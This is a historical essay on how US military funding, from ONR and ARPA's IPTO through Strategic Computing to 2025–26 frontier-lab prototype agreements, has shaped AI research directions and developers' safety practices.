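# How military funding has steered the goals and safety culture of AI developers

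## What military funding of AI is and what safety culture means

Military funding of artificial intelligence is money that defence ministries and armed services pay universities and companies to study, build or supply AI systems. In the United States, it is about as old as the field. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), a study of military calls for research proposals, describes the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) as arguably the first major investor in AI. The department still funds a lot of university research, and since 2024–25 it has also bought from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

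Military funding could change what AI developers try to build and how carefully they build it. It plausibly sometimes did, but it is harder to tell how much of any given change the funding caused, because researchers and companies have their own reasons for the directions they choose.

### The funders and the funded

The Office of Naval Research, founded in 1946, is the oldest of the main funders. It was meant to keep scientists contributing to military problems after the Second World War, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing. It paid for mathematics, conferences and whole computers. The Air Force set up a research office on the same model in 1950, and the Army did likewise. The Pentagon created its agency for advanced research, ARPA (later DARPA), in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. From 1962,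 ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) made the early open-ended grants to AI laboratories.

The mission of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon created in 2022, is to "accelerate DoD adoption of data, analytics, and AI" (CDAO, 2025). It mostly pays companies to adapt what they already sell, whereas the research offices pay for new research.

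The recipients have also changed. In the 1950s the government supplied roughly three-quarters of the computer field's funding, and federal contracts covered more than half of IBM's research and development. University laboratories became the main home of AI research, and some still depend heavily on the Pentagon. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research funding from it, as Widder and colleagues note. Defence contractors build the results into military systems. The frontier labs came last, when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI received prototype agreements in 2025. They already had products, investors and civilian customers, so a military funder has less leverage over them than over a professor whose students depend on the next grant.

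### From budget line to renewal

Each year, Congress passes a defence appropriations act that divides research and development funds among accounts for the Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force, plus a "defense-wide" account that includes DARPA. Each account is split into "program elements", the budget lines for particular activities. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts the total for fiscal year 2025 at $143.7 billion. Of that, 13% went to science and technology, the part that funds most of the university research. The largest share, 37%, went to upgrading systems that the forces already use or have approved for production. DARPA reports a budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026.

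Budget documents also sort the money by type of work. The two categories that matter most for universities are basic research (code 6.1) and applied research (6.2). *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (Sargent, 2022) reproduces the official definitions. Basic research seeks fundamental understanding in fields related to long-term national security, "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". Applied research looks for the means to meet "a recognized and specific need".

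Many researchers treat that line as a moral one, and take 6.1 money while refusing work on weapons. Widder and colleagues think the line is weaker than it looks. Among the calls labelled as basic research, they found one for an "Internet of Battlefield Things" and one that mentioned using laser sensing to support artillery targeting. In an internal debate, Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists counted an autonomous tactical vehicle named Crusher as "non-weapons" research because the university had not mounted any weapons on it. However, a call for proposals records only what an agency hoped to get. It isn't evidence of what the winners then did in the laboratory, since a professor may write a paragraph about battlefields and go on with the work already planned.

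At DARPA, programme managers turn budget lines into research. The agency has roughly 100 of them, overseeing thousands of researchers, according to the Computing Research Association's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021). A new manager is supposed to get a programme going as fast as possible, which means pitching it to the agency's leadership and answering the Heilmeier Catechism, a set of questions named after a former director: what the project is trying to do, how people do it today, what difference success would make, what it will cost and how anyone will know that it is working. Federal Times' *DARPA DSO director* (2017) reported that DARPA prints the questions on the back of staff identity cards and expects outside proposals to answer them too.

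After approval, the agency issues a public call for proposals, usually a "broad agency announcement" (BAA). A current example, DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), issued in August, cites the rules for both federal grants and procurement, so the call alone does not determine what kind of agreement a winner will get. Universities and companies submit proposals, and the agency chooses among them and negotiates awards.

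*ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's essay on Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of a large DARPA computing programme of 1983 to 1993, describes managers who awarded grants largely on their own authority and met the recipients once or twice a year to hear about progress. Good results brought more money, and managers were meant to stop funding dead ends. Managers typically leave within five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*, so a laboratory that depends on this money has to persuade a new person every few years, and that person has their own programme to prove.

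### Grants, contracts and prototype agreements

Since 1977, US law has distinguished between grants, which fund work that benefits the public, and procurement contracts, which the government uses to buy things for itself. The recipient of a research grant proposes the work, has considerable freedom in doing it, and owes reports and honest accounts more than a finished product. Under a procurement contract, the government specifies what it wants, and the standard terms in the Federal Acquisition Regulation govern costs, competition and much else.

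The prototype agreement exists partly because many technology companies dislike that book. It is formally called an "other transaction" agreement, a form Congress first let DARPA use in 1989, for research. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that the two sides can start from "a blank sheet of paper" and negotiate whatever terms suit the project. If a competitively awarded prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give the same company a production deal without further competition. Spending through these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. GAO also warns that they can reduce accountability and transparency.

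When the Pentagon and an AI developer negotiate an agreement from scratch, the developer can ask to include its own limits on use, which would be difficult under standard terms. The Pentagon can also ask for those limits to be removed.

Headlines about these deals usually give the ceiling, which is the most the government might pay. The amount "obligated", or legally committed, matters more. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's agreement at $200,000,000, with $1,999,998, about 1%, obligated at the time of award. The work was due to finish in July 2026, and Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted this with big technology contracts that spread their headline sums over as much as a decade. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial database's record of the agreement last modified on 31 March 2026, still listed the total obligated as $2.0 million, with the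 end date moved to June 2027. The record covers only that agreement, not any other route by which the Pentagon might pay for OpenAI's models.

Hardware deals can also shrink. The Army signed an agreement with Microsoft worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then later cut the programme back. By April 2025 it had obligated about $1.4 billion.

A funding ceiling can still matter, because a company may well change its behaviour for money it only hopes to get. But anyone who argues that $200 million bought a change in a lab's conduct should first check how much the lab had received.

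### Safety culture

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in 1986, in its report on the review meeting that followed the Chernobyl accident. People used the term without agreeing on what it meant, so the group tried to define it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). That report defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that, "as an overriding priority", safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance".

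Managers and staff share responsibility for this. Managers write a policy under which safety overrides production targets and project schedules when necessary, and they provide enough staff and money for people to work without undue haste. Large organisations also keep an independent internal unit that monitors safety and reports to senior management. Staff need a questioning attitude and a sense of personal responsibility, since people can follow good procedures mechanically and still miss something important. The group expected every organisation to respond to its list with "But this is what we do already", so it asked for tangible signs that someone could check.

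An AI developer with a safety culture in this sense would have at least the following:

- testing before release, with results that can actually delay a launch
- someone with the power to halt training or withdraw a model, whose job does not depend on shipping it
- reporting of incidents and near misses, without punishment for the people who report them
- outside review by people whom the developer does not control
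- limits on use, which the developer enforces through contracts, monitoring and refusals (a model's declining to carry out a request)

The last item has no close nuclear counterpart. The danger of an AI model depends heavily on what the customer does with it, whereas the danger of a nuclear power station doesn't depend on who buys the electricity. Developers and military customers are also most likely to disagree about this item. A developer may see a model's refusal as a safeguard, while a commander may see it as equipment that stops working in the middle of an operation, which is a different safety problem.

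The state's role also differs. In the nuclear scheme, government supports safety through laws and through regulators who can act without undue interference, while the Pentagon comes to an AI developer as a customer with missions and deadlines. It may still be a careful customer, since armed forces have strong reasons to want equipment that works and can insist on more testing than a consumer market would. But secrecy hinders outside review almost by definition. So it is better to assess the effect of military money on each item on the list separately than on safety in general.

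### Three ways a funder can steer

A funder can steer developers by selecting work, by setting terms and by threatening loss.

An agency can change a field without pressuring anyone, simply by selecting which research to fund. Students go where the stipends are, and ten years later the field has changed, although no researcher changed their mind. This makes selection powerful but very hard to prove, since there is seldom a public record of rejected proposals. Selection may also be weaker than it looks. Widder and colleagues argue that researchers also influence agencies, which write their calls around what researchers have to offer. Gwern goes further, comparing the good ARPA manager to a surfer who picks a wave that is already coming, and doubts that a small agency can make a technology work before its time. If that is right, selection mostly affects when work happens and who does it. The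 archives may not settle the question, because when Roland and Shiman asked DARPA interviewees to name one document from the programme that a historian could take at face value, the interviewees could not think of any.

Funding terms affect people who have already taken the money or are about to. They include milestones, the tests that decide whether a project continues, requirements for approval before publication, and the uses that a contract allows. These terms can make safety practices stricter or looser. Because they are written down, researchers can compare a developer's conduct before and after signing if the text is released.

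Threatening loss is the most visible of the three, but its effects can be misread, as the history of an early computer called Whirlwind shows. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began it for the Navy as part of a flight simulator. By 1949 it was using nearly 65% of the Office of Naval Research's mathematics budget, and the office planned to cut the project's yearly funding from $1.15 million to $250,000. The Air Force then stepped in with support, and the work contributed to a national air-defence system. The threatened cut explains why the project found a new customer, but it doesn't explain the computer's design, because the project's leader, Jay Forrester, had decided to build a general-purpose digital machine by early 1946.

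A threat can also affect much more than the contract in question. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. In 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### Main turning points

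- 1946: the Navy gets its Office of Naval Research.
- 1958: the Pentagon founds ARPA after Sputnik.
- 1962: ARPA's IPTO starts to fund computing and AI.
- 1969: Congress passes the Mansfield Amendment, which ties Pentagon research money to military functions.
- 1983: DARPA launches Strategic Computing, a ten-year push for machine intelligence.
- 1989: Congress lets DARPA use "other transaction" agreements.
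- 2018: Google decides not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after employees protest.
- January 2024: OpenAI drops the blanket ban on military use from its use policy.
- June and July 2025: four frontier labs win prototype agreements with ceilings of $200 million each.
- January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion.
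- March 2026: Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- August 2026: a federal judge in San Francisco strikes down a parallel designation under a different law.
- September 2026: an appeals court in Washington upholds the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one.
- October 2026: Anthropic petitions for a rehearing, as reported by Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

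## Open-ended grants to a few laboratories, 1950s to 1969

The first patron to influence who took part in AI was a private charity, the Rockefeller Foundation, although military agencies soon paid for most of the field. John McCarthy, then an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, asked the foundation to fund the 1956 summer workshop that gave AI its name. He applied with the young mathematician Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. The foundation's officers were sceptical, according to the National Research Council, and one of them pushed the applicants to invite a wider range of people. The foundation then granted $7,500, mostly for the academics' summer salaries and expenses, while companies paid for their own researchers.

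The Air Force, however, paid for almost all of the workshop's most impressive program, the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw had written to prove theorems in formal logic. The money came through RAND, the think tank the Air Force had set up after the war, and much of the programming took place on a RAND computer that the Air Force had also paid for. Yet nobody at RAND seems to have ordered a theorem prover. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991), Newell recalled that on his first day the head of RAND's mathematics department said he had bought all of Newell's time for the year, then gave it back and told him to do something interesting.

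These early patrons are hard to classify as either civilian or military. IBM, for example, did much of its research on federal contracts. McCarthy and Minsky's first AI group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) grew out of a spoken agreement with the director of a military-funded electronics laboratory. They got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they supervised some of the laboratory's mathematics students. IBM became less interested in AI, and around 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for it. The field had produced striking results by then, but it was still small and had no large patron.

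### Licklider's case for AI

IPTO, ARPA's computing office, grew out of the military's need for better command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and give orders. President Kennedy asked Congress for improvements in March 1961, and ARPA commissioned a study, which the Institute for Defense Analyses delivered that November. According to *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003), the study group treated automated command and control as the Pentagon's ultimate goal but warned that people commonly overrated what computers could do for it. The group also recommended basic research on pattern perception, problem solving, learning and decision making. These topics closely matched AI research at the time, so the Pentagon had a written reason to fund the field before IPTO existed.

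ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, valued scientific merit above immediate military relevance, and in 1962 he hired J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist, to run the new office. In the 1950s Licklider had worked on air defence displays at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which developed SAGE, the Air Force's network of radars and computers for tracking enemy bombers. He complained that SAGE used people mainly for tasks that had proved impractical to automate. He wanted people and computers to work as partners, with the computer doing the routine work and the person making the judgements. In his 1960 paper, *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, he asked readers to imagine a commander directing a battle with the computers of the day. The commander would formulate a problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and get a long sheet of numbers the following week.

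Licklider was cautious about what AI could offer. He had told the Air Force in 1958 that machines would need 10 to 20 more years before they could do much militarily significant thinking alone, and in 1960 he said it might take 500. In his 1964 paper on AI and command and control, he argued that AI researchers were already working, for their own reasons, on problems that "happen to be relevant and basic" to command and control, and that their tools would probably be useful to the military later, but he did not promise an automated commander.

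If that is right, a funder doesn't need to tell anyone what to do and can just pay good people to carry on. But nearly any research on thinking is relevant to command in this sense, so a sceptical official could not have used the argument to tell a good AI project from a bad one.

Licklider wanted the armed forces' money for the research, but he also seems to have believed that they had a real need for interactive computing. *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* (Russell, 2001) quotes an interview in which he recalled that few others shared his warm view of the armed forces.

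### Choosing people

IPTO had about $12 million in 1963, less than 5% of ARPA's budget, and $15 million in 1965. This was small by Pentagon standards but enormous for computing research. According to the National Research Council, IPTO did not send proposals to outside scientists for peer review. A programme manager with an idea usually had to convince only the heads of IPTO and ARPA. Grants ran for several years and paid for whole teams and their equipment. Robert Taylor, who took over the office in 1966, could not remember ever funding a single individual's work. The office could also ignore geography, whereas the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency for basic research, had to think about spreading its money around the country.

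With so few written objectives, the important decision was whom to fund, and Licklider mostly funded people he knew. Minsky had taken his seminar at Harvard. Minsky and McCarthy had both consulted for Bolt, Beranek and Newman, the Cambridge firm where Licklider worked before ARPA. He wouldn't fund the firm because of the conflict of interest. Of the first nine organisations on IPTO's list in 1963, four got money for AI: Newell's group at the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon), McCarthy's at Stanford, Minsky's at MIT, and the System Development Corporation, an offshoot of RAND.

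In Aspray and Norberg's *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988), Licklider describes how he managed the contractors. He thinks he told them that the programme's future would depend very much on what they suggested. He left it to other military research offices to make sure progress reports were written. A colonel in Licklider's office met the many strangers who came to sell ideas, and found something worth funding in perhaps one case in 30 or 40. An official elsewhere in the Pentagon, who wanted the money spent differently, got a younger man to write a letter doubting the value of the work. The younger man disliked the task and told Licklider, and the two agreed to forget about the letter.

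This arrangement was pleasant for those inside the circle and probably helped good work happen fast, but it gave outsiders few regular chances to question a project, on scientific grounds or any other. Each director could also pick his successor, which helped keep the leadership within the circle. Licklider chose Ivan Sutherland, whom he had met when Sutherland was a graduate student at MIT.

The largest award went to Project MAC at MIT, which began in 1963 and had received $25 million by 1970. It centered on time-sharing, which let many people use one large computer at once. Roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget went to AI, with few specific objectives. Each year's AI share was about a hundred times the size of the Rockefeller grant. IPTO justified the project to the military as command-and-control research, while Licklider later described his aim as a new way of thinking about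 computing.

Licklider had firm preferences about computing, and the grants reflected them. Eight of the first nine organisations funded had work related to time-sharing, including all four that received AI money. Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had proposed building a workstation around a local machine to study how people work with computers. Licklider asked him to connect a display to a time-shared computer in Santa Monica instead. Engelbart later called that first year "very unproductive" for his purposes.

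As Kita points out, time-sharing was an odd choice for an office devoted to command and control. The 1961 study had not mentioned it, and the early systems could not support the graphic displays that commanders would need. Licklider wanted it because he had long imagined a network of "thinking centers", large shared computers that scientists and engineers could consult. The open-ended grants left him, as programme manager, with a lot of power, and he steered researchers toward his own vision more than toward any stated military requirement.

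### What the money built

McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963 and founded its AI laboratory. In 1965 IPTO increased Stanford's allocation, which let the university upgrade its computers and start five large team projects. Edward Feigenbaum, a former doctoral student of Simon's, arrived the same year to continue ARPA-sponsored AI research, according to the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989). That year he and his colleagues began DENDRAL, a program that worked out the likely structure of organic molecules from chemical measurements. No military requirement seems to have driven that choice of problem.

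SRI, then a separate research centre with close ties to Stanford, set up its own AI group under Charles Rosen in 1966. The group's purpose sounded much more military. It was to develop "automatons capable of gathering, processing, and transmitting information in a hostile environment". This suggests a reconnaissance robot, but SRI built Shakey, an unsteady machine on wheels that moved among large blocks in a few prepared rooms. Even this required basic research on machine vision, language and planning. The group's planning program, STRIPS, searched for a sequence of actions that would turn the current situation into the desired one, and its influence has outlasted the robot by decades.

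Shakey's stated purpose is therefore a poor guide to the researchers' daily work, but it created an expectation that SRI would deliver a reconnaissance robot. When the Pentagon's demands changed in the 1970s, critics could judge SRI by its failure to deliver one, and ARPA moved money out of robotics.

The most important product of the grants may have been trained researchers. Because the contracts lasted several years, graduate students could rely on support until they finished their doctorates, and enrolment at the main centres grew rapidly. IPTO held annual meetings where its contractors presented and argued over their results, and separate conferences for graduate students. Stanford and Carnegie founded computer science departments in 1965. The National Research Council concludes that ARPA's long support turned AI into a scientific discipline, and quotes Newell recalling in 1984 that nothing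 of the kind "had been in our wildest imaginings".

The benefits were very uneven. MIT, Carnegie, Stanford and SRI formed a top tier, and universities such as Maryland, Pennsylvania and Texas formed a second. ARPA trained many young researchers in the top tier but did little to help them continue the same work at other universities. As an unintended result, many of these researchers took the methods into civilian settings.

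Without IPTO, AI would probably have continued as it had in the 1950s, in small groups supported by laboratories with other purposes. The field might have grown more slowly and been more varied. Most other public money for computing went to other uses. In 1967, NSF's computing office spent $11.3 million of its $12.8 million on university computing services, which left little for research of any kind.

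### Machine translation loses its sponsors

In the neighbouring field of machine translation, sponsors knew exactly what they wanted. American military and intelligence agencies needed to read Soviet science. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated selected Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. The demonstration drew wide publicity, and the government spent about $20 million on machine translation over the following decade.

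By 1964 the sponsors wanted to know what their funding was producing. The Pentagon, the CIA and NSF had the National Academy of Sciences convene the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Its members were not hostile to computers, and one of them, Alan Perlis, had run the computing centre at Carnegie.

The committee compared machine translation with human translation, a kind of test that would have been hard to apply to Project MAC. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive, and that there was no shortage of human translators. It concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and recommended research on the science of language and better tools for human translators. American funding for machine translation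 then largely stopped for about a decade, though the Air Force kept using it to read Russian documents.

In 1966 neither machine translation nor AI research had produced much that a commander could use. But the machine translation researchers had promised a product with a price per page, while the AI laboratories had promised progress on basic problems. Because the laboratories had few specific objectives, it was hard to show that they had missed any. This protected some excellent long-term research, and would have protected poor research just as well. Pierce was just as critical of speech recognition, and in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal he attacked those who believed that a machine could learn to follow continuous speech.

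### Did command and control shape the idea of intelligence?

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon paid for most of this work. Historians disagree about how deeply that affected it.

Paul Edwards, a historian of technology, thinks military influence reached the field's basic concepts. *The Closed World* (Edwards 1996) draws on SAGE, wartime psychology, cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) and the early history of AI to argue that Cold War planners came to see the world as a closed system that computers could monitor and control. Military projects helped make the computer a central metaphor for the mind, according to the book's description at SlugBooks, a bookseller. Once psychologists and engineers described both people and machines as processors of information, it became easier to fit people into large weapons systems. In an earlier essay, *Cyberpunks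 in Cyberspace*, Edwards writes of "strong, concrete connections" between this closed world and the "microworlds" of AI, the small artificial settings in which programs of the period worked, such as Shakey's rooms.

If he is right, it matters little that nobody gave the researchers orders. They could choose their own problems and still choose ones that suited command and control, because they had learned in that field what counted as a research problem.

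In the early 1950s Newell and several psychologists at RAND reproduced an Air Force air-defence centre in a laboratory. Crews of 20 to 30 people worked eight hours a day for up to a month, tracking simulated aircraft and deciding when to send up fighters. Newell and Shaw generated the false radar pictures by computer, so Newell's first use of a computer was for simulation rather than arithmetic. In November 1954 he heard Oliver Selfridge of Lincoln Laboratory describe a program that recognised patterns. Newell called it a conversion experience, and that weekend he went home and designed a system for understanding the people in the air-defence centre. The Logic Theorist followed within two years.

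The evidence for Licklider is similar. Kita traces Licklider's "thinking centers" to a 1957 manuscript titled "The Truly SAGE System", and he credited an Air Force command as the main funder of *Man-Computer Symbiosis*.

The opposing account, from the historians Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill and from the researchers themselves, is that the early grants came with few constraints. *Transforming computer technology*, by Norberg, O'Neill and Freedman, covers IPTO from 1962 to 1986 and lists theorem proving, natural language, pattern recognition and graphics among the work the early office supported. The National Research Council quotes this list and concludes that the categories were so broad that McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could regard their first 10 to 15 years of ARPA money as "essentially unfettered by immediate applications". Newell told Norberg that "the constraints were not there in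 the '60s". According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), he also described his career as aimed single-mindedly at understanding the human mind.

This evidence is good, but there is less of it than there seems to be. Norberg interviewed Newell and helped to interview Licklider, so the historians' accounts and the participants' are not fully independent. The National Research Council relied mostly on published accounts and interviews, and used few agency records. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020) repeats the "unfettered" passage almost word for word, so it is not independent evidence. The witnesses had also won the money, and people whom Licklider's colonel turned away might remember those years differently. The witnesses were speaking some 25 years later, after a much stricter period that would make the 1960s look generous. Newell's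 most vivid stories of easy money are about RAND and Carnegie's business school, not ARPA.

Edwards's argument has a different gap, because a shared vocabulary doesn't show which way the influence ran, or that AI would have had another idea of intelligence without the Air Force. Shannon was at Bell Laboratories when he published his papers on chess-playing machines in 1950. The Dartmouth proposal was a request to a charity, and it stated the field's founding conjecture, that a machine can simulate any feature of intelligence that can be described precisely enough. Mathematicians would probably have picked chess and formal logic under almost any patron. Licklider's example also fits Edwards's argument poorly, since he spent years arguing military planners out of their hopes for automation.

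Both accounts can be true in a moderate form. Norberg and O'Neill show that mostly nobody told researchers what to work on. Edwards asks where researchers got their sense of a good problem, and Newell and Licklider got theirs partly from air defence. Russell writes of a "consonance of interest" between the military's needs and research already under way, which seems about right for the early 1960s.

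Military money influenced the field's direction, as Engelbart's lost year shows, but command and control can't be the sole origin of an idea that people were already pursuing through chess and logic. Newell himself said that ARPA "certainly pulled the symbolic computer oriented folk together", meaning those who treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols. They had their approach before IPTO existed, but IPTO gave them the machines, the students and the annual meetings, and by the end of the decade their approach was close to being what people meant by AI. IPTO's support also left them dependent on a single patron when Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969.

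## Military usefulness as a condition of funding, 1969 to 1993

The Mansfield Amendment became law on 19 November 1969 as part of the act authorising the next year's defence spending. Its sponsor, Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana, believed the Pentagon was out of control in Vietnam and would do better to leave general science to agencies such as NSF. The National Research Council summarises the amendment as limiting the Pentagon to basic research of "direct and apparent" utility to specific military functions and operations. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) call it a ban on all basic research, a broader restriction than the council describes.

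Congress repealed the amendment the following year. By then the Pentagon had changed its policies to comply, and it kept the changes. Several of its basic computer science research programmes moved to NSF. In 1972 Congress added "Defense" to ARPA's name as a reminder of whom the agency was supposed to serve.

The agency kept funding AI, but officials watched it more closely. Under Licklider, much of the AI money had been part of larger projects such as Project MAC. Lawrence Roberts, who became IPTO's director in 1969, gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line and subprogrammes. People in the Pentagon, the administration and Congress could now see how much was spent on AI and ask what the money bought, and some members of Congress questioned the research on chess and checkers. Some of this scrutiny would probably have come without the Mansfield Amendment, because a growing office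 needs proper accounts.

Researchers began to feel constrained, and the National Research Council agrees that to some extent they were. Funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly shrank, but demand for interim reports and tangible results grew. Roberts later recalled that his office wrote its AI submissions to Congress to stress possible impact rather than theory. He also said that the office had to take on more development work, relative to research, to have a mix it could defend. So the amendment, which was in force for about a year, probably changed what IPTO paid for as well as how it described the work.

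### Lighthill and the cuts to robotics

In 1973 Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge professor of applied mathematics with no expertise in AI, surveyed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He concluded that its successes came from modelling in older disciplines rather than from AI itself, and was especially critical of robotics.

The report raised doubts in Washington too. The Pentagon set up a panel, the American Study Group, to assess DARPA's AI programme. The panel, which included some of the field's leading researchers, raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. Its work reached George Heilmeier, an assistant director of defence research who soon became DARPA's director. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI because it had committed heavily to robots.

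It is hard to say how much of this Lighthill's report caused. The historian James Fleck wrote in 1982 that it sharpened the focus of AI research considerably, but Saul Amarel, a computer scientist who later ran DARPA's computing office, said that "it didn't affect this country". The Pentagon had been asking for military relevance since 1969, and SRI's robot was easy to criticize on those grounds. The report probably gave officials a respectable scientific reason for cuts they were already inclined to make, and it may have helped direct those cuts at robotics.

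### Heilmeier's questions

Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, asked everyone who wanted funding the questions now called the Heilmeier Catechism. In the version that Roland and Shiman give, he also asked for milestones and "mid-term" exams.

Nothing on that list mentions the armed forces, and a pure mathematician could answer most of it. Heilmeier applied the military test separately. He mocked DARPA as "NSF West", a copy of the civilian National Science Foundation on the Pentagon's side of the river, and insisted that its job was to support the military's missions. By his own account, a group of AI researchers told him that his job was to get money to good people without asking questions, which he thought was irresponsible. When people told him that AI was too complicated to explain to outsiders, he studied the material himself. He went through the agency's contract orders until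 each one listed concrete deliverables and milestones.

Heilmeier cut basic research in AI and sharply reduced funding for speech recognition after a disputed five-year programme. Licklider, who had returned to run IPTO, clashed with him and left. But Robert Kahn, who managed DARPA's work on computer networks, could show that his networks worked and that the services used them, and he had no trouble getting money. It may have helped that he and Heilmeier had been graduate students together at Princeton. Heilmeier also promoted a simulated naval command centre and LISP machines, computers specialised for the programming language that most American AI researchers used. A new computer vision programme began around 1975, with the hope of usable results by 1980.

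At the start of the 1970s, about 60% of IPTO's money went to basic research and 40% to applied. In the second half of the decade those shares roughly reversed, and in fiscal 1980 basic research still got only 42%. The change began under Roberts, and Heilmeier sped it up. DARPA's whole budget also fell in real terms between 1970 and 1976, so AI researchers would have felt poorer under almost any director. Roland and Shiman report general agreement that Heilmeier's measures forced some useful reforms on the field, though its members bitterly resented them.

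### How Cooper sold Strategic Computing

Kahn became IPTO's director in 1979, on condition that its budget would grow. In September 1982 he proposed a six-year programme in microelectronics, supercomputers and AI, costing $648 million to $730 million. He thought all three fields were ready for large advances, and that useful products would follow if DARPA built up what he called the "technology base". He had little to say about what those products would be, and liked to compare asking for them in advance to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark what they would find.

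DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was an engineer who had run a NASA space centre. He believed in the programme but didn't think he could sell it in that form. When he sounded out influential members of Congress and their aides, they were friendly but told him that a request for $600 million or more needed a clear and hard-hitting case. Cooper also wanted products because he thought too much of DARPA's computing money ended in university papers, and that fixed goals with deadlines would pull the research towards industry and the armed forces.

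Kahn's next draft, in May 1983, therefore offered three military systems: an assistant for pilots, a battle management system and an autonomous underwater vehicle. By October a land vehicle had replaced the underwater vehicle, which gave the Air Force, the Navy and the Army one system each. DARPA could hardly have made this swap so easily if the services had requested the systems. Roland and Shiman conclude that neither Kahn nor Cooper listened very carefully to what the services wanted.

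The final plan reversed the logic of Kahn's proposal. He had imagined that better chips would lead to better computers, then to better AI, and finally to uses for it. In the October plan, the three military systems determined what the AI had to do, the AI requirements determined the computers, and so on down to the chips. In the May version, however, most of the first-phase budget was for the technology base that Kahn had wanted from the start. The military systems accounted for $130.5 million of the $689 million, or 19%.

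Cooper also cited the threat from Japan, whose government had announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" programme to build intelligent computers. Kahn and Cooper visited Japan and came home believing the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path, but Cooper used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said later. President Reagan signed the first appropriation on 8 December 1983.

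So the public case for Strategic Computing is weak evidence of why DARPA's officials wanted it. Opponents, including the computer scientists who protested that DARPA was building "killer robots", often took the military systems more seriously than Kahn did. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, also had doubts. He sat on a Pentagon advisory panel that endorsed the programme in 1984, but he dissented in part. He thought the plan favoured glamorous goals over achievable ones and might waste a generation of young scientists.

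Because Cooper had promised military systems in his sales pitch, work on them had to begin at the same time as the research they depended on. Contractors had to design around components that nobody had yet invented or use what was already on the market.

### The autonomous land vehicle

The plan called for an unmanned reconnaissance vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It would plan a route, steer by landmarks, avoid obstacles, inspect a target and report back. The planners estimated that the vision system alone would need a computer that could execute 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when comparable machines could execute 30 to 40 million.

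The Good Science Project, whose history of the three systems relies heavily on Roland and Shiman, reports that the Army saw no pressing need for such a vehicle and didn't help pay for its early development. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official behind it, wanted it mainly to push computer vision research further. He and a colleague, Ronald Ohlander, asked experienced vision researchers what was realistic. Kelly thought their answers were far too cautious and added about 20% to them. After some protest, they compromised.

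The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the contract, worth $10.6 million over 42 months, and the University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. DARPA brought the first demonstration forward by six months, to May 1985. The vehicle followed a road for about 1,000 metres in about 1,000 seconds. For roughly 15% of the way it steered by a stored guess about the road, because it moved faster than its computers could process the images. It passed a harder test that November and later reached 20 kilometres an hour on a longer course with some obstacles.

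These successes hid slow progress. A change in light or shadow could make the vehicle behave differently from one day to the next. DARPA invited the press and kept adding demonstrations, and the company could spend six months preparing for one. In one two-month period it ran 400 tests. A contractor supplied obstacle-avoidance software that worked on the demonstration road but not in a car park. Tuning a system to one road is also a safety problem, because engineers learn little about how it will fail on another.

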